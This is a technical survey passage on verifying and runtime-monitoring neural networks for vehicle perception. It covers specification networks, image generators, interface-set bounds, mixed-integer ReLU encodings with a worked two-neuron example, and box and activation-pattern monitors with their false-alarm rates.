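One way to avoid shared features is to give the detector the image itself. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call such a detector a specification network. In their example, a vehicle must brake at stop signs. They train a network g to detect them and state the property as "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate", where f is the network under verification. Their specification language allows several such networks in one property. They suggest that regulators or testing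 bodies such as Germany's TÜV might one day supply standard ones.

Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train g on different data from f, "to avoid systematic errors", and they also recommend a different architecture. A characterizer h can't fully meet this standard, because even if an engineer trains it on new images, its input features still come from the front part of the network under verification.

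The disadvantage is that the solver has to analyse both networks in full, starting from the input pixels. Xie and colleagues write the computation of every neuron in f and g as a constraint, add the negation of the property, and check whether all these constraints can hold at once. They built their tool on Marabou, a solver for neural networks. To keep the problem manageable, they shrank photographs of traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels, and their largest networks had three hidden layers of 35 neurons.

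One property Xie and colleagues checked was that whenever g detects a given class, f assigns the image to that class. On networks for handwritten digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. On the traffic-sign networks, it proved the property in every case, which they attribute to the low resolution of the images. This result would be more informative with accuracy figures for g, because the property is true of any f if g never detects the class.

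If the solver can choose any pixels, noise images are a problem again, because g may classify noise as a stop sign. Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which tends to do this badly for unfamiliar images. They restrict the property to images that the autoencoder reproduces with an error of at most ε. For a related property about the classifier's confidence, they compared counterexamples found with and without this restriction. None of those found without it looked close to the original digits, and many were random noise, while the examples they show with the restriction look much more like digits. But the autoencoder is also a trained network, so a solver may find noise that it reproduces well.

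Specifications with several networks also cause a practical problem. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, handles one network at a time, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. An engineer can get around this by merging the networks into one. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) does so for systems that combine several networks with logical rules, and exports the result as a single graph that existing verifiers accept. The same trick works for a characterizer and a tail, which already have the same input. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a language in which users write specifications in terms of the problem and compile them for a verifier. Such tools make a condition easier to write and reuse, but somebody still has to supply the detector for right-hand bends. (Mangal and colleagues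 take their concepts from a model trained on captioned images.)

### Describing the scene and generating the image

Another approach is to describe the situation in which the camera takes the picture. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. As in the competition's taxiing benchmark, an image generator supplies the controller's input. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables, numbers that account for other variation such as the visibility of the centre-line markings. An engineer can then state a condition as a range of positions or, for a road, a range of curvature.

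Because the aircraft's state is now explicit, they could follow it through time. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells, bounded the controller's steering in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it converges to a region near the centre line within 16 seconds. This result is stronger than a statement about single images because it describes where the aircraft goes.

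As with the benchmark, the proof covers only what the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. One version of the generator produced only views from between the painted dashes on the centre line, so a proof based on that version would not have covered any view with a dash.

To detect such gaps, Katz and colleagues used a verification tool to find the generated image closest to each training image, then measured the fraction of training images that had a match within a given distance. They call this fraction recall, and used it to identify the faulty generator. But the controller might still respond differently to a training image than to its closest generated match. Covering the training image as well would require a proof for all images within that distance of a generated one. They leave combining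 generated images with pixel noise to future work.

Driving scenes are harder to generate and verify than runways. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied an emergency braking system whose images have 24 times as many values as those of the taxiing system. The earlier method could not prove any starting state safe. They made progress by joining several time steps into one large network, which preserves the relation between the state and the controller's action, but 38% of the starting states in the greyscale version remained undecided.

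Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, attribute part of the difficulty to the latent variables. These have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range they should have, and a wide range allows images that the camera would never take. The researchers removed these variables, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. On four control problems, this made the bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But with only one image per state, a proof can't cover the same road in both sun and rain.

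Experiments by Geng and colleagues also show that a generator can depend too heavily on the network being verified. They train the generator both to reproduce the camera image and to make the controller act as it would on that image. When they gave the second goal a very high weight, the controller's actions hardly improved, while the image error rose to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its value without that goal. They write that the generator then fits the controller "rather than the camera". They chose a low weight to avoid this, but the problem resembles the one with shared features, because a model of the inputs is weaker evidence if it has learned from the network it is meant to help check.

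Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train their generator on images alone, without adjusting it to the controller. They keep the latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity, so that a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions, such as lighting. Using the earlier generator and an improved verification procedure, they proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells in the greyscale braking problem safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. On the colour version, using their own generator, they proved safety or found a failure in over 80% of the cells. They had to replace the attention-based distance estimator with a convolutional network that is easier to verify.

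Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. Size also limits this approach, because the solver has to analyse the generator together with the entire perception network. The images in these studies have between 128 and 9,216 pixels. With a characterizer at the cut layer, the solver can skip the layers before the cut, so this method can be used on networks far too large for a specification network or a generator.

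## Bounding the values at the cut and running the proof

With a cut layer and a characterizer in place, the engineer still has to choose an interface set. Cheng and colleagues consider three.

| Interface set | How the engineer obtains it | Does it contain the features of every image? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lists of d real numbers | No computation needed | Yes | The solver can choose features of any size |
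| S | Bound propagation from the pixels to the cut | Yes, with proof | Often far too wide |
| S̃ | Smallest and largest value of each feature over the training images | Known only for the training images | May leave out features of new images |

If the proof allows every list of feature values, the solver can often push the output into the risky range by setting one feature to a million, so in practice the choice is between S and S̃.

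### Why a proved set is often too loose

To compute S, the engineer gives every pixel the range 0 to 1 and passes these ranges through the front part. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which stores one range per neuron as a centre c and a radius r. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and biases b. The new centre is W·c + b and the new radius is |W|·r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

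Removing the minus signs makes the bounds loose, because effects that cancel in the network add up in the bounds. Suppose a layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, which both lie between −1 and 1. Applying this layer twice doubles each input, so the true range is −2 to 2. The intervals give −4 to 4, because they treat the sum and the difference as independent. After 20 such layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

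Real networks are less regular, but Mao and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of purely linear layers with random starting weights. The true width, as a fraction of the computed width, falls exponentially with the number of layers and polynomially with the number of neurons per layer. Their experiments on ReLU networks show that training with interval bounds makes the bounds much tighter but lowers accuracy, while other training methods barely tighten them. An engineer who receives a driving network trained only for accuracy should therefore expect loose bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) also notes that interval bounds often become vacuous on deep networks.

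Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, give a small example with ReLUs. Two inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1.1, and the network computes

- u1 = max(0, x1 − 2·x2)
- u2 = max(0, x2 − 2·x1)
- u3 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- v = max(0, 2·u1 + 2·u2 − u3)

Intervals give an upper bound of 12.4 for v, while the exact maximum is 6.2. The interval bound is too high because it allows u1 and u2 to be large at once. Both can reach 3.1, but u1 does so only when x1 is high and x2 is low, and u2 only when x1 is low and x2 is high.

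Methods such as CROWN give a tighter S, but even an exact S would contain the features of every noise image that the pixel ranges allow. Cheng and colleagues write that verification from such ranges always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture.

### Bounds taken from training images

For S̃, the engineer runs the training images through the front part and records the features. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, define the lower and upper bounds of feature i as

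- m_i = (smallest recorded value of feature i) − δ
- M_i = (largest recorded value of feature i) + δ

where δ is a small buffer that the engineer can adjust. If the recorded values of one neuron are 0, 0.1, −0.1 and so on up to 0.6, and δ is zero, its range is −0.1 to 0.6. The cost is one ordinary run of the front part per image. Depth does not loosen these bounds, because they come from values that the network really computed.

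A new image may still produce a feature value outside the range seen in training. If the new image and the n training images are drawn independently from the same source, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the largest value of a given feature. The new image therefore exceeds the training maximum with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The same bound applies to the minimum, so across d features the new image falls outside the box with probability at most 2d/(n + 1). For 512 features and 100,000 training images, this bound is about 1%.

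In practice, the risk may be higher, because video frames are not independent and the front part has already learned from the training images. The estimate also does not cover conditions missing from the data. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a toolbox for checking neural networks in vehicles that can measure such gaps. In one example, motorway images are classified by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 72 combinations. Six photographs from the A9 cover only six of these, or 8.3%. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, so the toolbox can instead count pairs of conditions, such as "night" with "wet road". The six photographs cover 32 of the 57 pairs, and the toolbox suggests which combination to photograph next.

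Cheng and Yan used a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network reads a 224-by-224-pixel camera image and outputs the horizontal position of the next waypoint. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, largely because of the limits of existing tools, and set the interface box from recorded values plus a buffer. They then drove the vehicle around the track and enlarged the box to include any value that fell outside it.

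Each enlargement requires a new proof, but it can often reuse most of the old one. Cheng and Yan kept the range that the old proof had used at each layer. If the values from the enlarged box still fall within the old range after two layers, the old proof covers the remaining layers. In their small example, the inputs originally went up to 1 and the old range of v went up to 12. When the inputs grew to 1.1, intervals gave an upper bound of 12.4, which is outside the old range, but the exact maximum was 6.2, which is within it. In four tests on the vehicle's networks, checking the enlarged box took between 0.16% and 5.27% as long as the original proof.

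### Bounds on differences between neurons

A box can leave out features that occur and still contain many that don't, because it ignores how the features depend on each other.

Cheng and colleagues report that recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum was often not enough, because the resulting box "can lead to huge over-approximation". In some cases, they also recorded the minimum and maximum difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer (n2 − n1, n3 − n2 and so on). With two neurons, the box is a rectangle, and bounds on the difference cut off two opposite corners.

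These bounds are easy to compute. A layer with 512 neurons has 511 differences between neighbouring neurons, compared with 130,816 between all pairs. Cheng and colleagues point out that one instruction in NumPy or TensorFlow computes all 511, which makes it practical to check them while the vehicle drives.

The order of the neurons limits how much this helps, because the numbering in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. Neurons 3 and 4 may be no more closely related than neurons 3 and 400. If the strongest relation is between two distant neurons, bounds on neighbouring differences restrict it only weakly. An engineer could instead bound the differences for the pairs that vary together most closely in the training data. Bounding the sum can also be useful for pairs in which one neuron rises as the other falls. The toolbox supports octagons, which can bound the sum and difference of any pair.

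Cheng and colleagues do not report how much the extra bounds helped. Le and colleagues measured a similar effect in a network that reconstructs an image from a radio signal. Like a tail, their decoder receives a list of intermediate values instead of an image. The radio channel rotates all these values by the same unknown angle, but a box treats each value as if it could change independently. When they described the rotation by its two shared coordinates instead, the median bound on the reconstruction error fell from 0.46 to 0.27 for their large model. With an angle of up to 10 degrees, they certified 192 cases as safe, compared with 19 using the box.

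Their relation came from the physics of the channel, whereas the difference bounds come from training images. Each bound an engineer adds to S̃ removes features that the solver could choose, but may also remove features that a new image will produce.

### Writing one ReLU for a mixed-integer solver

A mixed-integer solver accepts linear equations and inequalities over real and integer variables. Weighted sums and batch normalisation already have this form, but the ReLU needs a simple reformulation.

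Let x be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, with l ≤ x ≤ u, and let r be its output. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ x
- r ≤ u·a
- r ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes r ≤ x. Together with r ≥ x, this gives r = x, and r ≥ 0 means x cannot be negative. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes r ≤ 0, so r = 0, and r ≥ x means x cannot be positive. These are the two phases of the ReLU. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact whenever l and u are valid bounds. If the engineer sets u too low, the inequalities exclude values that can occur, and the solver may return a false UNSAT.

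When l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the phase is known and the ReLU needs no variable a. The encoding requires finite bounds, so it can't handle the set of all lists of real numbers directly. With S or S̃, the engineer computes l and u for every neuron in the tail by propagating the set forward.

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) used an earlier version with one constant M in place of −l and u. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) sets M to the larger of −l and u, which it notes makes the bounds slightly worse. The constant must be small because solvers begin with a relaxed version of the problem, in which a can take any value between 0 and 1. At x = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed version allows r up to 500 with M = 1,000. With l = −1 and u = 3, it allows r only up to 0.75. The solver has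 to split the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 more often when the relaxed version is looser.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much these bounds matter on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they replaced their normal bounds, computed for small changes to one image, with bounds valid for any possible image, the average time per query rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, excluding a one-time hour spent computing the new bounds. The average number of cases the solver explored rose from about 2 to about 650. A tight interface set should therefore speed up the solver as well as make a proof more likely.

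Other layers need different encodings. Tjeng and colleagues encode max-pooling with one 0-or-1 variable per input. The softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, contains exponentials that linear constraints can't express. But the 2017 paper on maximum resilience shows how to leave it out if the property only compares probabilities. Class i is at least α times as probable as class j exactly when its score is at least ln(α) higher, and this condition is a linear inequality.

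### The full query on two neurons

The complete query has four groups of constraints:

1. The features lie in the interface set.
2. The output follows from the features through the tail, with every ReLU encoded as above.
3. The characterizer returns 1. Its own ReLUs need the same encoding, and its score must be at least 0.
4. The output meets the risk condition.

The answer is SAT if some values satisfy all four groups at once.

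A network with two features at the cut, n1 and n2, is small enough to work through by hand. The tail computes

- r1 = max(0, n1 − n2)
- r2 = max(0, n1 + n2 − 1)
- y = r2 − 2·r1

where y is the steering suggestion and negative values mean left. The characterizer returns 1, for "bends right", when n1 + n2 ≥ 2. Suppose the training data consist of five images with the following features.

| Image | n1 | n2 | n1 − n2 | n1 + n2 | Bends right | Steering y |
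|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | −1 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | Yes | 0.9 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | Yes | 2.5 |
| E | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | Yes | 1.8 |

With no buffer, the box is 0 to 2 for both features. The engineer wants to show that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend, and defines "far left" as y ≤ −0.5. Within the box, n1 − n2 ranges from −2 to 2, and n1 + n2 − 1 ranges from −1 to 3. The query is therefore

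- 0 ≤ n1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ n2 ≤ 2
- r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ n1 − n2, r1 ≤ 2·a, r1 ≤ n1 − n2 + 2·(1 − a)
- r2 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ n1 + n2 − 1, r2 ≤ 3·b, r2 ≤ n1 + n2 − 1 + (1 − b)
- y = r2 − 2·r1
- n1 + n2 ≥ 2
- y ≤ −0.5
- a and b are each 0 or 1

The answer is SAT, and (2, 0) is one point that satisfies the query. There, r1 = 2 and r2 = 1, so y = −3, and the characterizer returns 1 because the features add up to 2. This point is a corner of the box, where the features differ by 2, but in the training images they never differ by more than 0.5.

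The engineer adds the recorded bounds on the difference, −0.5 ≤ n1 − n2 ≤ 0.5. Since n1 + n2 ≥ 2, r2 is at least 1, and since n1 − n2 ≤ 0.5, r1 is at most 0.5. So y is at least 1 − 2·0.5 = 0, and the query is UNSAT. The tail does not steer left at all on any features that the characterizer accepts and the interface set contains.

The new bounds also let the solver avoid a case split. With the old bounds of −2 and 2 for r1, a solver that lets a be a fraction can set r1 to 1.25 when the difference is only 0.5, which gives y = −1.5. It must then try a = 0 and a = 1 separately. With bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, r1 can't exceed 0.5 even when a is a fraction, and the relaxed problem has no solution.

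A stricter property is that the network never steers straight on a right-hand bend. If "straight" means −0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.1, the query is SAT even with the difference bounds. At (1.25, 0.75), r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 1, so y = 0. All three training images of right-hand bends have y of at least 0.9, so checking those images alone would not have found this counterexample.

The proof about "far left" needs the characterizer. Without it, the query is SAT again at the point (0.5, 0), where r1 = 0.5, r2 = 0 and y = −1. Image B has these features, so the point is reachable and the counterexample is genuine. But if image B shows a left-hand bend, the network is right to steer left, so we would not want it to satisfy the property without its condition.

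Some systems have inputs simple enough that they need no characterizer. The 2018 toolbox paper by Cheng and colleagues gives the example of a network that chooses which car an adaptive cruise control should follow. Its input is a list of up to ten detected vehicles, and some places may be empty. The network should never choose place 9 or 10 when both are empty, and an engineer can write both the input condition and the output condition as linear constraints. The toolbox's verification function takes the network, a lower and an upper bound for each input, further constraints on the inputs, and the risk condition. An engineer can pass an interface box as the bounds and difference bounds as the further constraints.

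### The Audi network

Cheng and colleagues examined a network that computes the next waypoint and orientation for a vehicle to follow. It runs as a hot standby, ready to take over from the usual system. They built S̃ from their A9 motorway images, with difference bounds in some cases. To run the proof, they wrote a variation of nn-dependability-kit that reads TensorFlow models and translates the query into a mixed-integer program.

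They report two results in words:

- They could prove, under the assumption that the features stay inside S̃, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.
- They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight when the road bends to the right.

They mention the far-left property as one of "some properties" that they proved, but do not say how many they tried. They also do not report the size of the network or its tail, the run times, the number of training images, or which outputs count as "far left" or "straight". The case study shows that the method can produce a conditional proof for an industrial network, but not how large a tail it can handle or how often it succeeds.

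Cheng and colleagues suspect that the failure on "straight" is mainly due to a limitation of the network. They do not say whether the solver returned a violating point, or whether they looked for an image that would produce one. The failure could also have come from an interface set that was too loose, or from a characterizer that accepted features of roads that don't bend.

The property itself may also be too strict. The tail can be somewhat inaccurate and still never output "far left" on a right-hand bend, but "straight" is close to the correct output when the bend is gentle. As a road changes gradually from straight to a sharp right-hand bend, the characterizer has to switch from 0 to 1 at some point, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. If the switch happens at a gentle bend, a good network will still be steering almost straight there. An engineer would have a better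 chance of proving "never steer straight on a strong right-hand bend", because its two conditions are further apart.

### Reading an UNSAT answer

An UNSAT answer holds for every point in the interface set that the characterizer accepts. With S, this covers every image the characterizer accepts, but with S̃ it covers only those whose features lie inside S̃, so a runtime monitor has to check that they do.

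After a successful proof, the engineer can check how much wider the interface set could be. In the two-neuron example, if the difference can range from −D to D, the smallest possible y is 1 − 2D, and the proof works as long as D is below 0.75. The recorded differences only required D = 0.5, so the bounds can be widened to 0.7 without breaking the proof, and fewer new images will fall outside them. The box could also be larger, because the proof doesn't depend on its limits.

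Mixed-integer solvers can also find the smallest y instead of answering yes or no. If the risk begins at −0.5, a minimum of 0 means the tail has some margin. A minimum of −0.49 would also give UNSAT, but retraining the network slightly could easily invalidate the proof.

### Reading a SAT answer

A violation reported by an incomplete solver may be a false alarm even for the tail. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes such cases, in which the reported point actually satisfies the property. The engineer can test any reported point by running the tail on it, which takes a fraction of a second.

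An exact solver returns features on which the tail violates the property, apart from rounding errors, but it is unclear whether any image produces these features. The point (2, 0) in the example looks doubtful because its difference is four times the largest one recorded. The point (1.25, 0.75) is harder to dismiss because it satisfies every recorded bound. However, the characterizer's score there is exactly 0, which is borderline, so an image with these features might not show a right-hand bend.

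The engineer has three main ways to proceed:

- Tighten the interface set. Difference bounds removed (2, 0), and bounds on other pairs, or several small boxes around clusters of training images, can remove more. For S, the engineer can use a more precise form of bound propagation.
- Move the cut to an earlier layer. The solver then computes how the later features depend on each other, instead of choosing them independently. The query becomes larger, and the engineer needs a new interface set and a new characterizer at the new cut.
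- Search for a real image. The engineer can start with the training image whose features are closest to the reported point, which is image C for (1.25, 0.75). From there, the engineer can collect similar photographs or change the pixels step by step to bring the features closer to that point. A person then has to judge whether the result still shows a right-hand bend.

An engineer who keeps tightening S̃ with new bounds until the solver returns UNSAT is choosing the assumption to fit the proof. Each added bound may hold for all the training images and still fail on a new one. It is safer to decide which kinds of bound to use before running the solver, and to test the bounds on images not used to set them.

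If the search produces a realistic image of a right-hand bend on which the whole network steers in the forbidden way, the property is false and the network needs to change. If it finds no such image, the property remains undecided, because an image that produces those features may still exist.

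## Monitoring the assumption, and what may then be claimed

The runtime monitor checks in three steps whether the features of an image lie inside S̃, as the proof assumes:

1. Read the features z, which the network computes anyway on the way to its output.
2. Compare each feature with its lower and upper bound. If the proof used difference bounds, compare the differences between neighbouring features with those too.
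3. Raise a warning if any comparison fails.

In the two-neuron example, both features must lie between 0 and 2, and their difference between −0.5 and 0.5. An image with the features (1.8, 0.9) is inside the box, but the difference between them is 0.9, so the monitor raises a warning. The tail's output for this image is 1.7 − 2·0.9 = −0.1, which is almost straight and well short of the limit of −0.5 for "far left". The warning means that the proof doesn't cover this image, not that the steering suggestion is dangerous.

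The monitor has to test every bound the solver relied on. Suppose an engineer proves the property with the difference bounds but monitors only the box. The violating point from the previous section, with features (2, 0), then passes the check.

The check takes very little computation. For 512 features it needs 511 subtractions and 2,046 comparisons per image, while a large vision network performs millions of multiplications.

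### What the vehicle does with a warning

Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that raises a warning, but they do not say how the vehicle should respond. It could discard the network's suggestion and follow another system, slow down, or ask a driver to take over. The choice is harder for the Audi network because it is a hot standby. If it is steering, the usual system has probably failed already, and the vehicle may have no other source of waypoints. The vehicle would then need a simpler fallback, such as braking gently along the last path that passed the check.

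False alarms limit how drastic the vehicle's response to a warning can be. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 108,000 images per hour. If the monitor wrongly warns on 0.1% of them, it gives 108 false warnings per hour, and no passenger would accept an emergency stop for each. The engineer could require five warnings in a row before the vehicle reacts, but the proof does not cover those five images, and at 108 km/h the vehicle travels about 5 metres while the camera records them.

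Cheng and colleagues argue that engineers should monitor the features even without a proof, because a feature value outside its range can indicate that the training data are incomplete or that the vehicle has left its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. After the drive, an engineer can collect the flagged images, label them and decide whether to enlarge the interface set.

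### How often a familiar image leaves the box

The previous section gave an upper limit of 2d/(n + 1) on the probability that a new image falls outside a box built from n images with d features. This limit holds whenever the n + 1 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

| Features d | Images n | Limit for the box alone | Limit with neighbouring differences |
|---|---|---|---|
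| 5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 512 | 21,000 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 512 | 1,024,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Difference bounds add d − 1 quantities, each with a minimum and a maximum, so the limit becomes 2(2d − 1)/(n + 1). The true rate may be much lower, because an image that breaks one bound often breaks several. The limit applies to the average rate over the boxes that an engineer might obtain from different samples of images. The engineer can measure the rate for a particular box by running the monitor on new images and counting the warnings.

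The engineer should build the box from a separate calibration set rather than from the training images. Training adjusts the weights to fit its own images, which can give those images unusual features, such as stronger responses from certain neurons. A new image had no influence on the weights, so it is not exchangeable with the training images. Adding the training images to the box afterwards keeps the limit valid, since it can only enlarge the box, but a larger box is harder to prove safe. In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) allow for a separate set in their monitor, which also records a range for each neuron. For a network trained on ImageNet photographs, they computed the ranges from 100,000 ImageNet test images.

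Video frames also cause a problem because they are not independent. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, assigned whole airport runways to either the training or the validation set, because images of the same runway were too similar to split at random. The same reasoning applies to images from the same drive. If 10,000 images come from only 20 drives, the engineer can at best treat the drives as exchangeable. With five features, the probability that a new drive contains at least one image outside the box is then at most 10/21, or 48%.

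The limit no longer holds if conditions change. In the first snow of winter, the new images are not exchangeable with a calibration set from the summer, and the monitor may raise warnings constantly. It may also raise none, for example if fog weakens the response of every neuron and leaves all the features inside their usual ranges. The calculation limits how often the monitor warns about familiar images but gives no minimum for how often it detects unfamiliar ones, so that rate has to be measured.

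### Monitors based on activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each ReLU in a late layer was on (above zero) or off. For each class, they stored the on-off patterns of all training images the network had classified correctly. In operation, the monitor raises a warning if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a chosen number of neurons.

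They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. The first three columns below give their settings and results, and the last two are calculated from those results.

| Differing neurons allowed | Images with a warning | Warnings on misclassified images | Misclassified images that get a warning | Correctly classified images that get a warning |
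|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

When two neurons are allowed to differ, the monitor gives no warning for almost all correctly classified images, but it also misses 84% of the misclassified ones. In a test on the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign classifier, the monitor flagged 33% of the images when it allowed no differences and 4.6% when it allowed three. The share of flagged images that were misclassified rose from 10% to 55%.

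Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical detector, because it warns only when the pattern is absent from the stored set. They expect real roads to differ from any test set, which would make a claim about probabilities hard to certify. Their point about what a warning means is fair, but an absent pattern does not imply a wrong answer. Even at the strictest setting for digits, which had the fewest false alarms, about two-thirds of the warnings were for images that the network had classified correctly.

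On-off patterns are also a poor interface set for a proof, because they record that a neuron is above zero but place no upper bound on it. The solver could therefore assign it an arbitrarily large value.

### Monitors based on boxes

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) replace the patterns with minimum and maximum values. They group the training images of each class into clusters with similar features and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an image only if its features lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class. If the monitor checks several layers, the image must pass at every layer.

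To test the monitor, they trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and then ran them on images from all the classes. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. For the digit classifier, it checked four layers on 10,000 images in about 2 seconds, while the activation-pattern monitor took 17 seconds to check one layer. Building the activation-pattern monitor for a layer of 84 neurons used up the 8 gigabytes of memory available to it, and the construction failed.

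Detection and false alarms depended on the size of the boxes. When the network was trained on five digits and the other five were treated as unknown, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. The traffic-sign data contained fewer than 1,000 images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

They also tried octagons, which bound the differences and sums of every pair of neurons. Octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes in four layers, and the boxes detected more unknown digits with fewer false alarms. Difference bounds may still be useful in a proof, where they are meant to exclude features that the solver could otherwise choose.

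Separate boxes have an advantage over one large box in a proof because they leave out the empty space between clusters. The engineer needs an UNSAT answer for each box, but each query covers a smaller region. A waypoint network has no classes, so the clusters would have to come from the features alone.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also draws boxes around the features of misclassified training images. If the features of a new image lie only in a box for correct answers, the monitor accepts the image. If they lie in both kinds of box, it returns "uncertain", and otherwise it rejects the image. Frequent "uncertain" results indicate that the boxes are too large or that the network doesn't separate the images it gets right from those it gets wrong.

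They built 480 such monitors for a digit classifier and tested them on digits and pictures of clothing. Most of the monitors wrongly rejected very few digits but accepted many pictures of clothing. With smaller clusters, they accepted considerably fewer pictures of clothing. The output layer was usually the best one to monitor for the digit classifier, but for a clothing classifier, the fourth layer from the end was usually better. A monitor that supports a proof must be placed on the cut layer, although adding monitors on other layers does not affect the proof.

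*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) presents a monitor designed to avoid false alarms caused by small changes in the image. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, described in the previous section, widens each range by a buffer that the engineer chooses, whereas this monitor's ranges are based on a calculation of how much a limited change could alter each neuron's value. The engineer chooses an earlier layer, which can be the input, and a maximum change Δ for its values. Bound propagation then gives a range for each neuron at the monitored layer for every training image, and the monitor stores a range that covers all of them. For example, if two values a and b at the earlier layer can each change by up to 0.1, a neuron that computes 3a − b can change by up to 0.4, while one that computes a can change by only 0.1.

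This construction guarantees that no image within Δ of a training image at the chosen layer causes a warning, but not that the monitor will detect a bad image. Widening the ranges to reduce false alarms also enlarges the set the solver must search, which may make the proof fail.

### Evaluations in 2026

Recent monitors often calculate a score instead of accepting or rejecting an image. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many monitored values fall outside the best-fitting box for the predicted class. The paper tests the score on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting images unlike the training data. The table shows how many familiar images would get a warning if the threshold were low enough to detect 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

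| Training data | False alarms, very different images | False alarms, similar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41% | 61% |
| ImageNet-200 | 33% | 64% |
| ImageNet-1K | 35% | 72% |

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the very different images include handwritten digits and textures, and the similar ones are other small photographs of objects and animals. Averaging the score over all the classes that the network treats as possible lowered the ImageNet-1K rates to 22% and 66%. Methods that do not use boxes also have this difficulty. SCALE, the best method in the comparison for similar images on ImageNet-1K, still had a false-alarm rate of 60%. A driving system would need a far lower false-alarm rate, so its monitor would detect far fewer unfamiliar images.

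Yahiaoui and colleagues also compared monitoring only the layer just before the output, a plausible place to cut the network, with monitoring earlier layers as well. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. On CIFAR-100, adding two convolutional layers raised AUROC from 83.5% to 88.0% for unfamiliar images that were very different from the familiar ones, but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.5% for similar ones. Apparently, strange textures show up more clearly in earlier layers, but unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs do not.

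Hinkamp and colleagues count the neurons outside their ranges in a similar way. On 12 tabular datasets, all three versions of their monitor averaged an AUROC of at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method. On photographs, using 17,664 neurons of a vision transformer, their monitor scored 0.97 at separating ordinary images from a mixture of astronomical pictures and animal-based optical illusions. These images differ from the training data much more than a snowy motorway differs from a dry one.

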